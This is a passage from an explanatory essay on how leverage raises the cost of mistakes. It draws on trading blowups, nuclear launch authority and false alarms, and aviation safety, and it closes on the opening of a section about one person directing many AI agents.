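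The same errors can also be harmless for a long time. Knight's broken code sat on its servers for seven years. CrowdStrike sent out several rules of the faulty type before one crashed anything. In September 1998, at least ten hedge funds with more than $100 million of capital had leverage above 10 to 1, and only LTCM is widely known.

Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk kept using test data from a weekend drill when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Ten months later, another system sent mistaken orders.

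The PRA describes three earlier incidents at Citigroup's London firm:

- In May 2018, staff bought 2 million shares for a client without making the matching sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million.
- In November 2020, a software update applied price limits to the wrong orders and caused a minor loss.
- In May 2021, a bug sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all. The exchange spotted it first, because the bug had also disabled the controls that should have raised the alarm.

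These incidents suggest that errors are far more common than disasters, and that most of them cost a large firm very little. They also offer evidence on whether firms strengthen their safeguards as the possible losses grow. Citigroup acted on its warnings, and the PRA accepts that it fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors had raised. But in November 2020 the auditors found that only 61% of the controls they tested in the trader's part of the business were effective, and 18 months later Citigroup still lacked the limit on the whole basket.

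Even so, the regulators gathered these near misses to explain accidents that had already happened. A firm that fixed all its systems after a small loss would have had no large loss and no public report. Evidence from before the accident that covers more than one firm is therefore stronger. In August 2020 the PRA had written to the firms it regulates about the industry's lack of progress on trading controls, which suggests that Citigroup was not unusual.

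Operational-loss records are better still, because they include losses that never made the news. Curti, Frame and Mihov used them to study large US banking companies, so the link between size and damage does not rest on famous cases alone. But these records leave out the errors that somebody caught in time, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from them. Voluntary incident reports, like those Leaver and Reader studied, can include harmless errors, but only those that staff notice and choose to report. To estimate how often an ordinary slip becomes a large loss, a firm would have to record both caught and uncaught errors, along with the size of the order or the number of machines each one could have affected.

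## What does giving one person nuclear launch authority do to the cost of a mistake?

The Citigroup trader canceled the mistaken order within minutes. A US president who ordered a missile launch by mistake could not do the same, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile or disarm it in flight. The president also needs no one's consent to give the order, an arrangement known as sole authority.

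A president could believe a false alarm and retaliate against an attack that is not happening, or could unwisely start a nuclear war despite having accurate information and plenty of time. Safeguards against one of these mistakes often do nothing to prevent the other.

### From warning to launch

Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the procedure for responding to an attack, drawing partly on interviews with former officials:

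1. **Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Staff at command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon assess the data and can alert the president within minutes. Ground radars, which provide a separate check, can pick up long-range missiles about 10 minutes after launch.
2. **Conference.** Senior military and civilian advisers join the president on a secure line. Some may be out of reach, and the president can ignore the rest.
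3. **Choice.** The president picks from a list of prepared attacks, which a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football". The president can also ask for a new plan or wait. Analysts put the time for this decision at under 10 minutes.
4. **Authentication.** The president proves his identity with a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The code does not unlock the weapons.
5. **Transmission.** The Pentagon's command centre converts the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute.
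6. **Launch.** Crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. A president who wants to fire the US land-based missiles before the attack destroys them has to decide within that time. The president could instead accept losing them and wait, because US submarines at sea would probably survive.

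Launch crews work under a two-person rule, which the Kennedy administration introduced so that nobody would ever be alone with a nuclear weapon. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews have to turn their keys to launch them. A single crew therefore can't start a war, but the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the squadron would launch 81% of the time.

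Launch crews in underground bunkers can't easily judge the order, because they have almost no information about why the president gave it. They also have to presume that it is legal. Any objection would have to come earlier, from the senior officers who speak to the president. Over the decades, officials added locks, codes and second signatures to nearly every step of the launch process except the president's decision.

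### Why one person decides

Sole authority began as a way to restrain the military. President Harry Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the war secretary and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved in July 1945. Under that order, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves reported that another would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote back that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

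The military asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The weapons had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. That September the National Security Council adopted a policy paper, NSC-30, which reserved the decision for the president.

Truman reduced the number of people whose errors could start a nuclear war, but his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, increased it again. Eisenhower feared a surprise attack and gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers all urged him to revise those orders, and he did. Later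 presidents took back the remaining permissions, and the last formal one seems to have ended in 1992.

By then the usual argument for sole authority had changed. Truman had meant it to make nuclear use less likely, while later officials valued it mostly because one person could respond quickly.

The damage from a mistake also depends on which attacks the president can order. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a history of presidents from Truman to Biden, reports that the smallest attack in the war plan officers showed Richard Nixon used 1,750 nuclear weapons. Kennedy, Nixon and Jimmy Carter all asked for smaller options, but military planners resisted, and civilian officials secured truly limited ones only under Ronald Reagan. A smaller option reduces the damage from a bad decision but may also make that decision easier to take, which is partly why many Pentagon officials opposed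 limited options.

### The American false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet attack. Somebody had mistakenly fed a test scenario into the live warning system. Defence secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo that has since been declassified, along with William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The screens showed more than 200 missiles from submarines alone, but NORAD's satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, noticed contradictions like this within a minute, and officials ruled the alarm false in under six minutes. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft still took off.

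Accounts of that morning conflict. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Documents from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, indicate that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the warning, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown had firsthand reports, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

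A faulty chip caused the next year's false alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines were open. These looked like real warnings but had zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles at about 2:26 a.m. and more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

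Staff at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD could not see the false messages because it had no screen showing what it was sending. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

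NORAD then added the missing screen and changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that in most conditions they should check the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a 3 a.m. phone call about a mass missile attack. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoir that Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when he learned that the warning was false. Kimball dates the call to Brzezinski to June 1980, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts it in November 1979.

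### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The evidence for the two best-known Russian cases comes more from the participants' later accounts. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He later said that he doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm, although by his own account he was far from certain. Ground radars then found nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

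Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but he could not have launched anything himself, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a launch would have required confirmation from several sources. Nobody can know what his superiors would have done with a warning, but they might have been inclined to believe it, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were terrible.

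On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracking the rocket worked out within minutes that it was not heading for Russia. Specialists still disagree about how serious the alert was, but it was caused by an ordinary failure to pass on a message.

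### How close did the alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater firmly rejected the idea that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war, and they had good evidence. Officers assessed warnings in up to three stages, and the president joined only at the last. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 147 first-stage conferences about possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached the second stage, and no incident had ever reached the third. The bomber crews who started their engines did so to avoid being destroyed on the ground, and they were still a long way from being sent to attack.

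The officers caught the errors because they could compare independent sources. Satellites detect heat, radars detect the missile itself, and some of their data went straight to the other command posts without passing through NORAD's computers. At Citigroup, by contrast, one failed price feed had disabled two checks.

Still, four serious incidents are too few to prove the system was safe. If one such incident in five would have led to a disastrous decision, all four would still have ended well 41% of the time. That rate is surely too high, but the record alone can't rule it out. The errors were also fairly easy to spot, and they happened in peacetime. If a more convincing false alarm had come during a crisis, officers might have needed more time to spot the error than a real attack would have allowed. After a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon, Odom, then a White House military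 aide, told Brzezinski it had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

In 1980, Brown wrote to Carter that there was no chance of anyone taking irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data, according to Time. But he also called the situation "very serious" in a message to Carter quoted by the National Security Archive.

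Human error can still set off a false warning. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents an alert about an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message. The military had detected no missile, so the alert did not reach the president as a warning of attack. During a war, though, people might have wondered whether hackers had blinded the sensors.

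Nobody knows the yearly chance of a nuclear war starting by mistake, but even a small chance adds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 1% every year. The chance of getting through a century without such a war is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is just under 10%.

The absence of a nuclear war so far is decent evidence against a steady yearly risk of 4% or more, but not against one of 1%. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years. The chance of going that long without a nuclear war would be 46% at a risk of 1% a year, and only 4% at a risk of 4% a year.

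### Is one cautious person safer than a committee?

Presidents have mostly tried hard to avoid using nuclear weapons, according to Kos and Gibbons. Briefings on the war plans horrified many of them, and some were more cautious than their advisers. In 1954 Eisenhower rejected a proposal to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the heads of the armed services unanimously recommended a surprise bombing attack on the Soviet missile sites, but Kennedy chose a blockade. Kos and Gibbons suggest that giving one person the responsibility may encourage restraint.

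These cases are a good argument against letting generals decide, as Truman also believed, but a weaker one against requiring a second person's consent. A veto would have let the service chiefs block a launch, but it would not have let them force the attack on Cuba they wanted.

The history of restraint also has exceptions. Nixon told Time magazine that he had considered using nuclear weapons on four occasions, and according to a 2023 book, Donald Trump discussed using them against North Korea in 2017. Kos and Gibbons say that no president has seriously contemplated striking another nuclear-armed state first, but that depends on how much discussion counts as serious. No president has had to respond to a real nuclear attack, so the record can't show how well a president would judge one.

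Defenders of sole authority also argue that it deters attack. If an enemy believed that American leaders would still be debating when its missiles landed, it might hope to win by striking first. Several officials would also be harder to reach in time than one. These are strong reasons for letting a president retaliate alone, but they apply much less to a first strike, when no missiles are on the way. Even in retaliation, submarines reduce the need to hurry because they can survive an attack and fire later.

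The critics' main concern about false alarms is time pressure. Reagan wrote in his autobiography that he might have six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and asked how anyone could reason at such a moment. Friedman found that security officials were too certain of their judgments, a bias called overprecision, which would make this problem worse.

Presidents also get ill, drunk and distracted, and officials have improvised checks on their launch authority because the system lacked them. In 1974 Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically, and his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the military to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out any nuclear order. Schlesinger had no legal power to impose that condition. In 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if Trump gave such an order, but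 Milley was not in the chain of command.

Some lapses are less dangerous because they make it harder for a president to order a launch, which weakens deterrence but can't directly start a war. Jimmy Carter reportedly sent a suit to the dry cleaners with his authentication card in it, and Bill Clinton lost his card for months. Gerald Ford once left Air Force One without the aide carrying the nuclear football.

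A president who suddenly demanded a nuclear strike would face resistance. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask what was going on and call in senior officials, and that they must refuse an illegal order. CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) also rejects the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons however they please.

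The protection is much weaker when the order is legal but unwise. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, told Knight-Boyle that the system offers little defence against a president who is erratic during a war. For example, he said, a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians could be legal if the president's advisers could show that it would save 170 million Americans. That calculation depends on predicting what Russia would do next, which is the kind of estimate that people hold too confidently. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes to an order more often than to a refusal.

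### Proposals for reform

In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with sole authority. The table draws on descriptions of the main proposals for change by Knight-Boyle and by Erin Dumbacher in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*

| Proposal | Mistake it could prevent | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Congress must approve any first strike | Unwise first strike | It may limit the president's constitutional powers, especially once a war has begun |
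| The defence secretary must certify a first strike as valid and legal | Illegal or unauthorised first strike | Officials may disagree about whether an enemy attack has already started |
| A second official must agree to every launch | Both | The official may be dead, out of reach or loyal to the president who appointed them |
| Take land-based missiles off high alert | Response to a false alarm | Some may not restart, and rivals might race to restore theirs in a crisis |
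| Decide during an attack but launch later | Response to a false alarm | Enemies and allies may doubt that the response will come |
| Build missile defences to gain time | Response to a false alarm | Rivals can build more missiles to overwhelm them |
| Declare that nuclear weapons are only for deterring nuclear attack | Unwise first strike | Allies want protection against other devastating attacks too |

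A briefing paper from the think tank CSIS reports a general worry that limits on the president's launch authority could delay the response to an imminent attack. The legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts proposed requiring the defence secretary to confirm that a launch order is valid and the attorney general to confirm that it is legal. To avoid delay, they would waive both requirements during an enemy attack.

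Knight-Boyle finds drawbacks in every proposal and concludes that sole authority may be the best available system for as long as nuclear weapons exist. That seems too pessimistic about first strikes. If nobody is attacking, a president can usually wait an hour for a second official, or that official's deputy, to approve a launch. How much a second signature would help depends on who gives it. Someone who would refuse half of all unwise orders would halve the risk of one being carried out, but a loyal appointee might refuse hardly any. Members of Congress would be more independent, but slower and harder to consult in secret.

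Reducing the danger from false alarms is harder, because waiting gives a president time to discover an error but could also let a real attack destroy the country's land-based missiles. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina think the delay is worth that risk, since deterrence does not require an immediate response. Weaver replies that if both countries took their missiles off alert, whichever put them back on alert first in a crisis might be tempted to strike. He would instead put more bombers and submarines on alert, so that losing the land-based missiles mattered less, but an enemy might see that as preparation for an attack.

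Congress has shown little interest in any of this. In January 2025, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced their bill to require congressional approval for a first strike. Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill that May that would require the defence secretary's certification. Dumbacher thought such legislation was unlikely to advance. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

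### The Iran war and human control

The war between the United States and Iran revived the debate in 2026. Three months after the American strikes of 28 February, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump showed many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise nuclear use. Judging a politician's mind from a distance is unreliable, and Trump had told the United Nations in 2025, speaking of nuclear weapons, that "we just can't ever use them". But the case for a check on first strikes does not depend on a diagnosis. By Weaver's account, the existing system protects least against bad judgment during a war, whoever is president.

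Governments have more readily agreed not to let machines make the decision. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and in 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress stated in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year that artificial intelligence (AI) should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision. Strategic Command still plans to use AI to help people decide faster.

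These commitments set out a broad principle, and *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, November 2026) argues that countries need to turn it into working safeguards. Dumbacher, who worked on the agreement with China, thinks the main danger is that AI will feed false information into the warning or command systems. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught false warnings by checking them against satellite and radar data. If software combined all that data into a single assessment, and nobody had time to check the underlying data, a president could have full control of the decision and still launch because of a computer error.

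## Which safeguards keep large means from producing large accidents?

Commercial flying is the strongest evidence that greater leverage need not bring greater disasters. Two pilots can kill hundreds of people with one mistake, yet flying has become far safer over the past half-century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying per boarding, from an accident or a deliberate attack, fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade (MIT News, *Study*).

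IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average. One Air India crash accounted for 241 of those deaths. Single years vary a lot because fatal accidents are so rare. There was one for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the fatal accident rate of jets fell by 60% between the last two decades, while departures rose by 22%. Boeing leaves out the Air India crash because investigators had not established its cause, but including it would only raise the decade's count from 31 fatal accidents to 32.

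### How flying became safer

Better aircraft explain part of the improvement. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares successive generations of jets. Those introduced from 1980 have better navigation displays and systems that warn of approaching ground. Their rate of fatal accidents in which the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground was 87% lower than the previous generation's. Many jets introduced from 1988 have computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, and their rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 91% lower than that of the generation before them. Airbus makes most of these newer jets, and training and regulation improved over the same decades, so the percentages probably overstate the technology's effect. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries were still 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding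 as those in the safest group, although airlines there fly many of the same models.

Crew training made it easier for junior staff to stop a captain's mistake. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off run without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another Boeing 747 was still on the runway, but the captain dismissed the question, and 583 people died in the collision. Airlines then developed crew resource management, which teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of this training and found that crews generally learned from it and often behaved differently. The studies did not establish that it reduced accidents, which is hard to show because accidents are so rare.

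Checklists help with steps that experts know well but sometimes forget. In Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew skipped the checklist that would have reminded them to set the wing flaps for take-off. A warning system should have caught the omission, but it had no electrical power, and 156 people died.

Pilots also learn from other crews' mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early on the way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, so pilots don't have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations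 that people report to NASA within ten days.

Accident investigators are independent of the regulator too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't make rules, but it can criticise the FAA for making bad ones. But other countries can learn only from published investigations. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Lampert (2026) reports in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* that only about half of investigated accidents lead to a published final report.

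Safety data help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Gizmodo reported 15,214 earlier close encounters, 85 of them serious. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA did not analyse such data sufficiently or act in time, and it did not follow recommendations from its own local controllers.

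### What each safeguard changes

In the expected-loss formula, n × p × (1 − c) × D(L), safeguards can lower the error rate p, raise the catch rate c, or reduce the damage D, either by limiting it in advance or by making recovery possible.

Training and checklists lower the error rate, but they take time, and people skip them when they are in a hurry or treat them as paperwork. In surgery, the effect of checklists has varied. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical checklist. But when hospitals across Ontario introduced checklists under pressure from the provincial government, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant drop in deaths. The first study had no control group, so other improvements may have helped. The Ontario hospitals reported very high compliance, so some staff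 may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

A second person or department can help catch more errors. In finance, the standard safeguard is separate settlement, in which traders do not control the staff who record and pay for their trades. This requires time and salaries, and managers may give it up for a trader who seems to be making a fortune, as they did at Barings. Managers may also give up a second person for no good reason. On the night of the Washington collision, one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress that enough staff were available to split the job.

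People can also stop paying attention to a check. Someone who has to approve every action of an AI agent may start clicking through the requests, as Citigroup's traders did with their warnings.

Hard limits reduce the damage from errors that nobody catches. The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, took effect in 2011. Before then, some brokers let clients send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names without any checks. Brokers must now automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these blocks, so a client in a hurry can't turn them off. The checks slow orders slightly and sometimes block good ones.

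The rule did not protect Knight Capital in 2012, because the firm had not connected its limit to its router. At Citigroup's London desk, which was outside the American rule, similar limits stopped $248 billion of the mistaken order. Firms seldom publish the orders they block, so the losses the rule has prevented are hard to estimate.

Limits on bank leverage reduce L itself. Under the international Basel III standard, a bank's core capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, which caps leverage at about 33. This cap is generous, since a 3% fall in assets could still wipe out the capital. The limit also treats a safe government bond like a risky loan, which gives banks a reason to choose the loan. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2020) found that European banks affected by the limit took slightly more risk, but their extra capital more than offset this. The main drawback is that banks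 may cut back on safe, low-profit business.

Banks can meet a leverage limit on reporting dates without cutting their average leverage. Benjamin Munyan (2015) found that foreign banks, many of which reported only their quarter-end leverage, cut their borrowing in one US market by about $170 billion just before the quarter ended and then resumed it. Regulators also sometimes relax the limit. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve let large banks leave government bonds and central-bank reserves out of the calculation for a year, so that the limit would not discourage them from buying bonds during a market panic. Leverage can also move to firms that bank rules do not cover, such as hedge funds.

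Staged releases limit the damage a faulty software update can do, roughly as position limits do for a bad trade. They make customers wait longer for updates, and companies are most tempted to skip them when an update is urgent, as security updates often are.

The last resort is to cancel or reverse an action after it has been ordered. A delay between an order and its effect gives people time to cancel, but it is a serious drawback when speed matters. Exchanges can also reverse trades that were clearly mistakes. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks with the most extreme price moves. Cancelling more would have taken money from investors who had traded in good faith.

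Backups can undo even a very large error if they work. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted its main database. GitLab had five methods of backing up or copying its data, and none of them worked properly. Emails warning of failed backups had not been reaching staff. The company recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier. Backups therefore need continued testing as well as storage space.

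### When two checks fail together

Suppose two checks each miss 1 error in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same error 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that disables both:

chance that both miss = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081

About 1 in 925 errors gets past both checks, so adding the second check cuts the number that get through only about ninefold, not a hundredfold. Nearly all of those errors get through because the checks share a cause of failure. A third check with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about 1 in 1,000. Keeping two checks but halving the share of failures with a common cause would lower it to about 1 in 1,700.

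This limits how far a firm can offset greater leverage by adding more checks. The trading desk described earlier caught 98% of its slips, and would need to catch 99.998% to offset a thousandfold increase in order size. If a tenth of its misses had a common cause, extra checks of the same kind could not raise the catch rate above 99.8%, which would offset at most a tenfold increase.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several engineering failures in which redundant parts failed together. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash and lost all four engines. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to assume their instruments were wrong if they showed it. The engines restarted once the plane dropped out of the cloud. In 1996 the guidance computer on an Ariane 5 rocket shut down when it produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer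 failed in the same way because it was identical, and the rocket broke apart.

In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three of the hydraulic systems the pilots needed to steer. The crew steered a little by varying the power of the other two engines, with help from an instructor travelling as a passenger. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. The captain, Al Haynes, credited crew resource management for the teamwork.

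Human checks can also fail from a shared cause. In the Washington tower, an assistant was supposed to alert the main controller to traffic conflicts. But combining the airplane and helicopter jobs gave both of them more to do, and when the automatic conflict alert sounded, the assistant was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The satellites and radars that exposed the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 were better checks because they worked independently.

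### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways that nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought that safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity.

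Knight Capital fits Perrow's theory well, because several harmless-looking software changes combined unexpectedly and left staff very little time to react. Barings does not, because Leeson's losses built up over two and a half years and a proper check of one account would have exposed them. Aviation has also had accidents of the kind Perrow describes. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down to make the plane handle more predictably. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and after false readings it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

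Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described how American aircraft carriers land jets on a moving deck with young crews whose members are constantly replaced. They attributed the ships' safety to continual training, overlapping checks, and a practice of letting whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor who sees a problem can stop a landing. The Berkeley group came to call these "high-reliability organisations", and considered backups essential even though efficiency-minded managers saw them as waste.

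Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow's supporters can say that a complex system with a good record has not had its accident yet, while the other side can say that a supposedly reliable organisation that has a disaster wasn't really a high-reliability organisation. The carrier crews also practise the dangerous part of their job every day, which people in charge of nuclear weapons cannot do.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the theories. He found many more close calls than the official record had suggested, and some of them came from safety equipment, as the false alarms of June 1980 did. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blamed the problems on the "inherent limits of organizational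 safety" rather than incompetence, which puts him closer to Perrow.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the plants less safe, for three reasons. An extra guard might be working with the terrorists. Each guard might become less alert, assuming the others were watching. And managers who felt safer might take more risks. The design researcher Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates reduced alertness with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers disable safeguards that get in their way, for instance by propping open a locked door.

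Sagan illustrated the effect of reduced alertness with a model in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, two guards together have an 84% chance. Five guards have only a 56% chance, because each is 15% effective, and six have no chance.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the chance of stopping an attack rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, the chance climbs to nearly 100%. Bunn also points out that guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, so a larger force could make each of them more effective. He suggested resolving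 the question with mock attacks, which nuclear plants already hold. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms using a computer simulation, which cannot show how strong they are in practice.

Sagan is right that an extra check can reduce safety, but I don't think he shows that it usually does. Airliners have kept their spare engines, duplicate controls and second pilot while fatal accident rates have fallen. The lesson is to ask whether a new check could fail for the same reasons as the old ones, and whether people will become less careful because of it.

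### Why other fields find it harder to learn

Aviation is unusually well placed to learn from its mistakes. It has many small failures to study, as 43 of the 51 accidents in 2025 killed nobody. Flight recorders help investigators find out what happened, often within a year or two. Nearly everyone involved has a reason to report problems, because pilots usually die in the crashes they cause and one airline's crash can frighten another's customers. Each crash does limited damage, so the industry survived the hundreds of fatal accidents it learned from.

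Other fields meet these conditions only in part:

| Field | Frequent small failures? | Fast feedback? | Shared interest in reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry and trading software | Yes | Yes, often within minutes | Weak, because firms fear fines and embarrassment |
| Large leveraged investments | Few that reveal the main risk | No, a bad strategy can pay for years | Weak, because rivals could trade against a fund that revealed its positions |
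| Widely used software updates | Yes | Yes | Partial, because customers notice crashes but companies can keep near misses private |
| Nuclear launch decisions | A few false alarms, but no decisions to retaliate | Yes for warnings, none for decisions | Weak, because governments keep errors secret from rivals |

Trading desks and software companies could copy much from aviation. They already have plenty of small errors to learn from, and mainly lack a confidential way to share them. Regulators could give firms that report near misses some protection from penalties, as the FAA does for pilots, but this protection should not cover deliberate concealment.

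Reporting would help much less with the largest investments or with nuclear weapons. For these, people have to set limits before they have evidence from failures, which means lower leverage for funds and a second person's consent for a nuclear first strike. Such limits are the hardest to defend politically, because for years they may seem to be a burden that prevents nothing.

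## What has gone wrong when one person directs AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as answering in text. The person whose instructions it acts on is its principal. By late 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one person could run many agents at once.

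Suppose someone directs 20 agents, and each does a day's work in an hour. Together they do 20 days of work in that hour. A manager with 20 staff can get the same amount done, but has to pay 20 salaries, and the staff take a whole day to carry out a bad instruction, so somebody has more time to notice it.

### Whose mistake was it?

Agents also make their own mistakes, so an accident involving one may have little to do with its principal's judgment. One way to tell is to ask whether a competent and faithful assistant with the same instructions and information would have done the same damage. If so, the agent carried out its principal's mistake rather than making its own.

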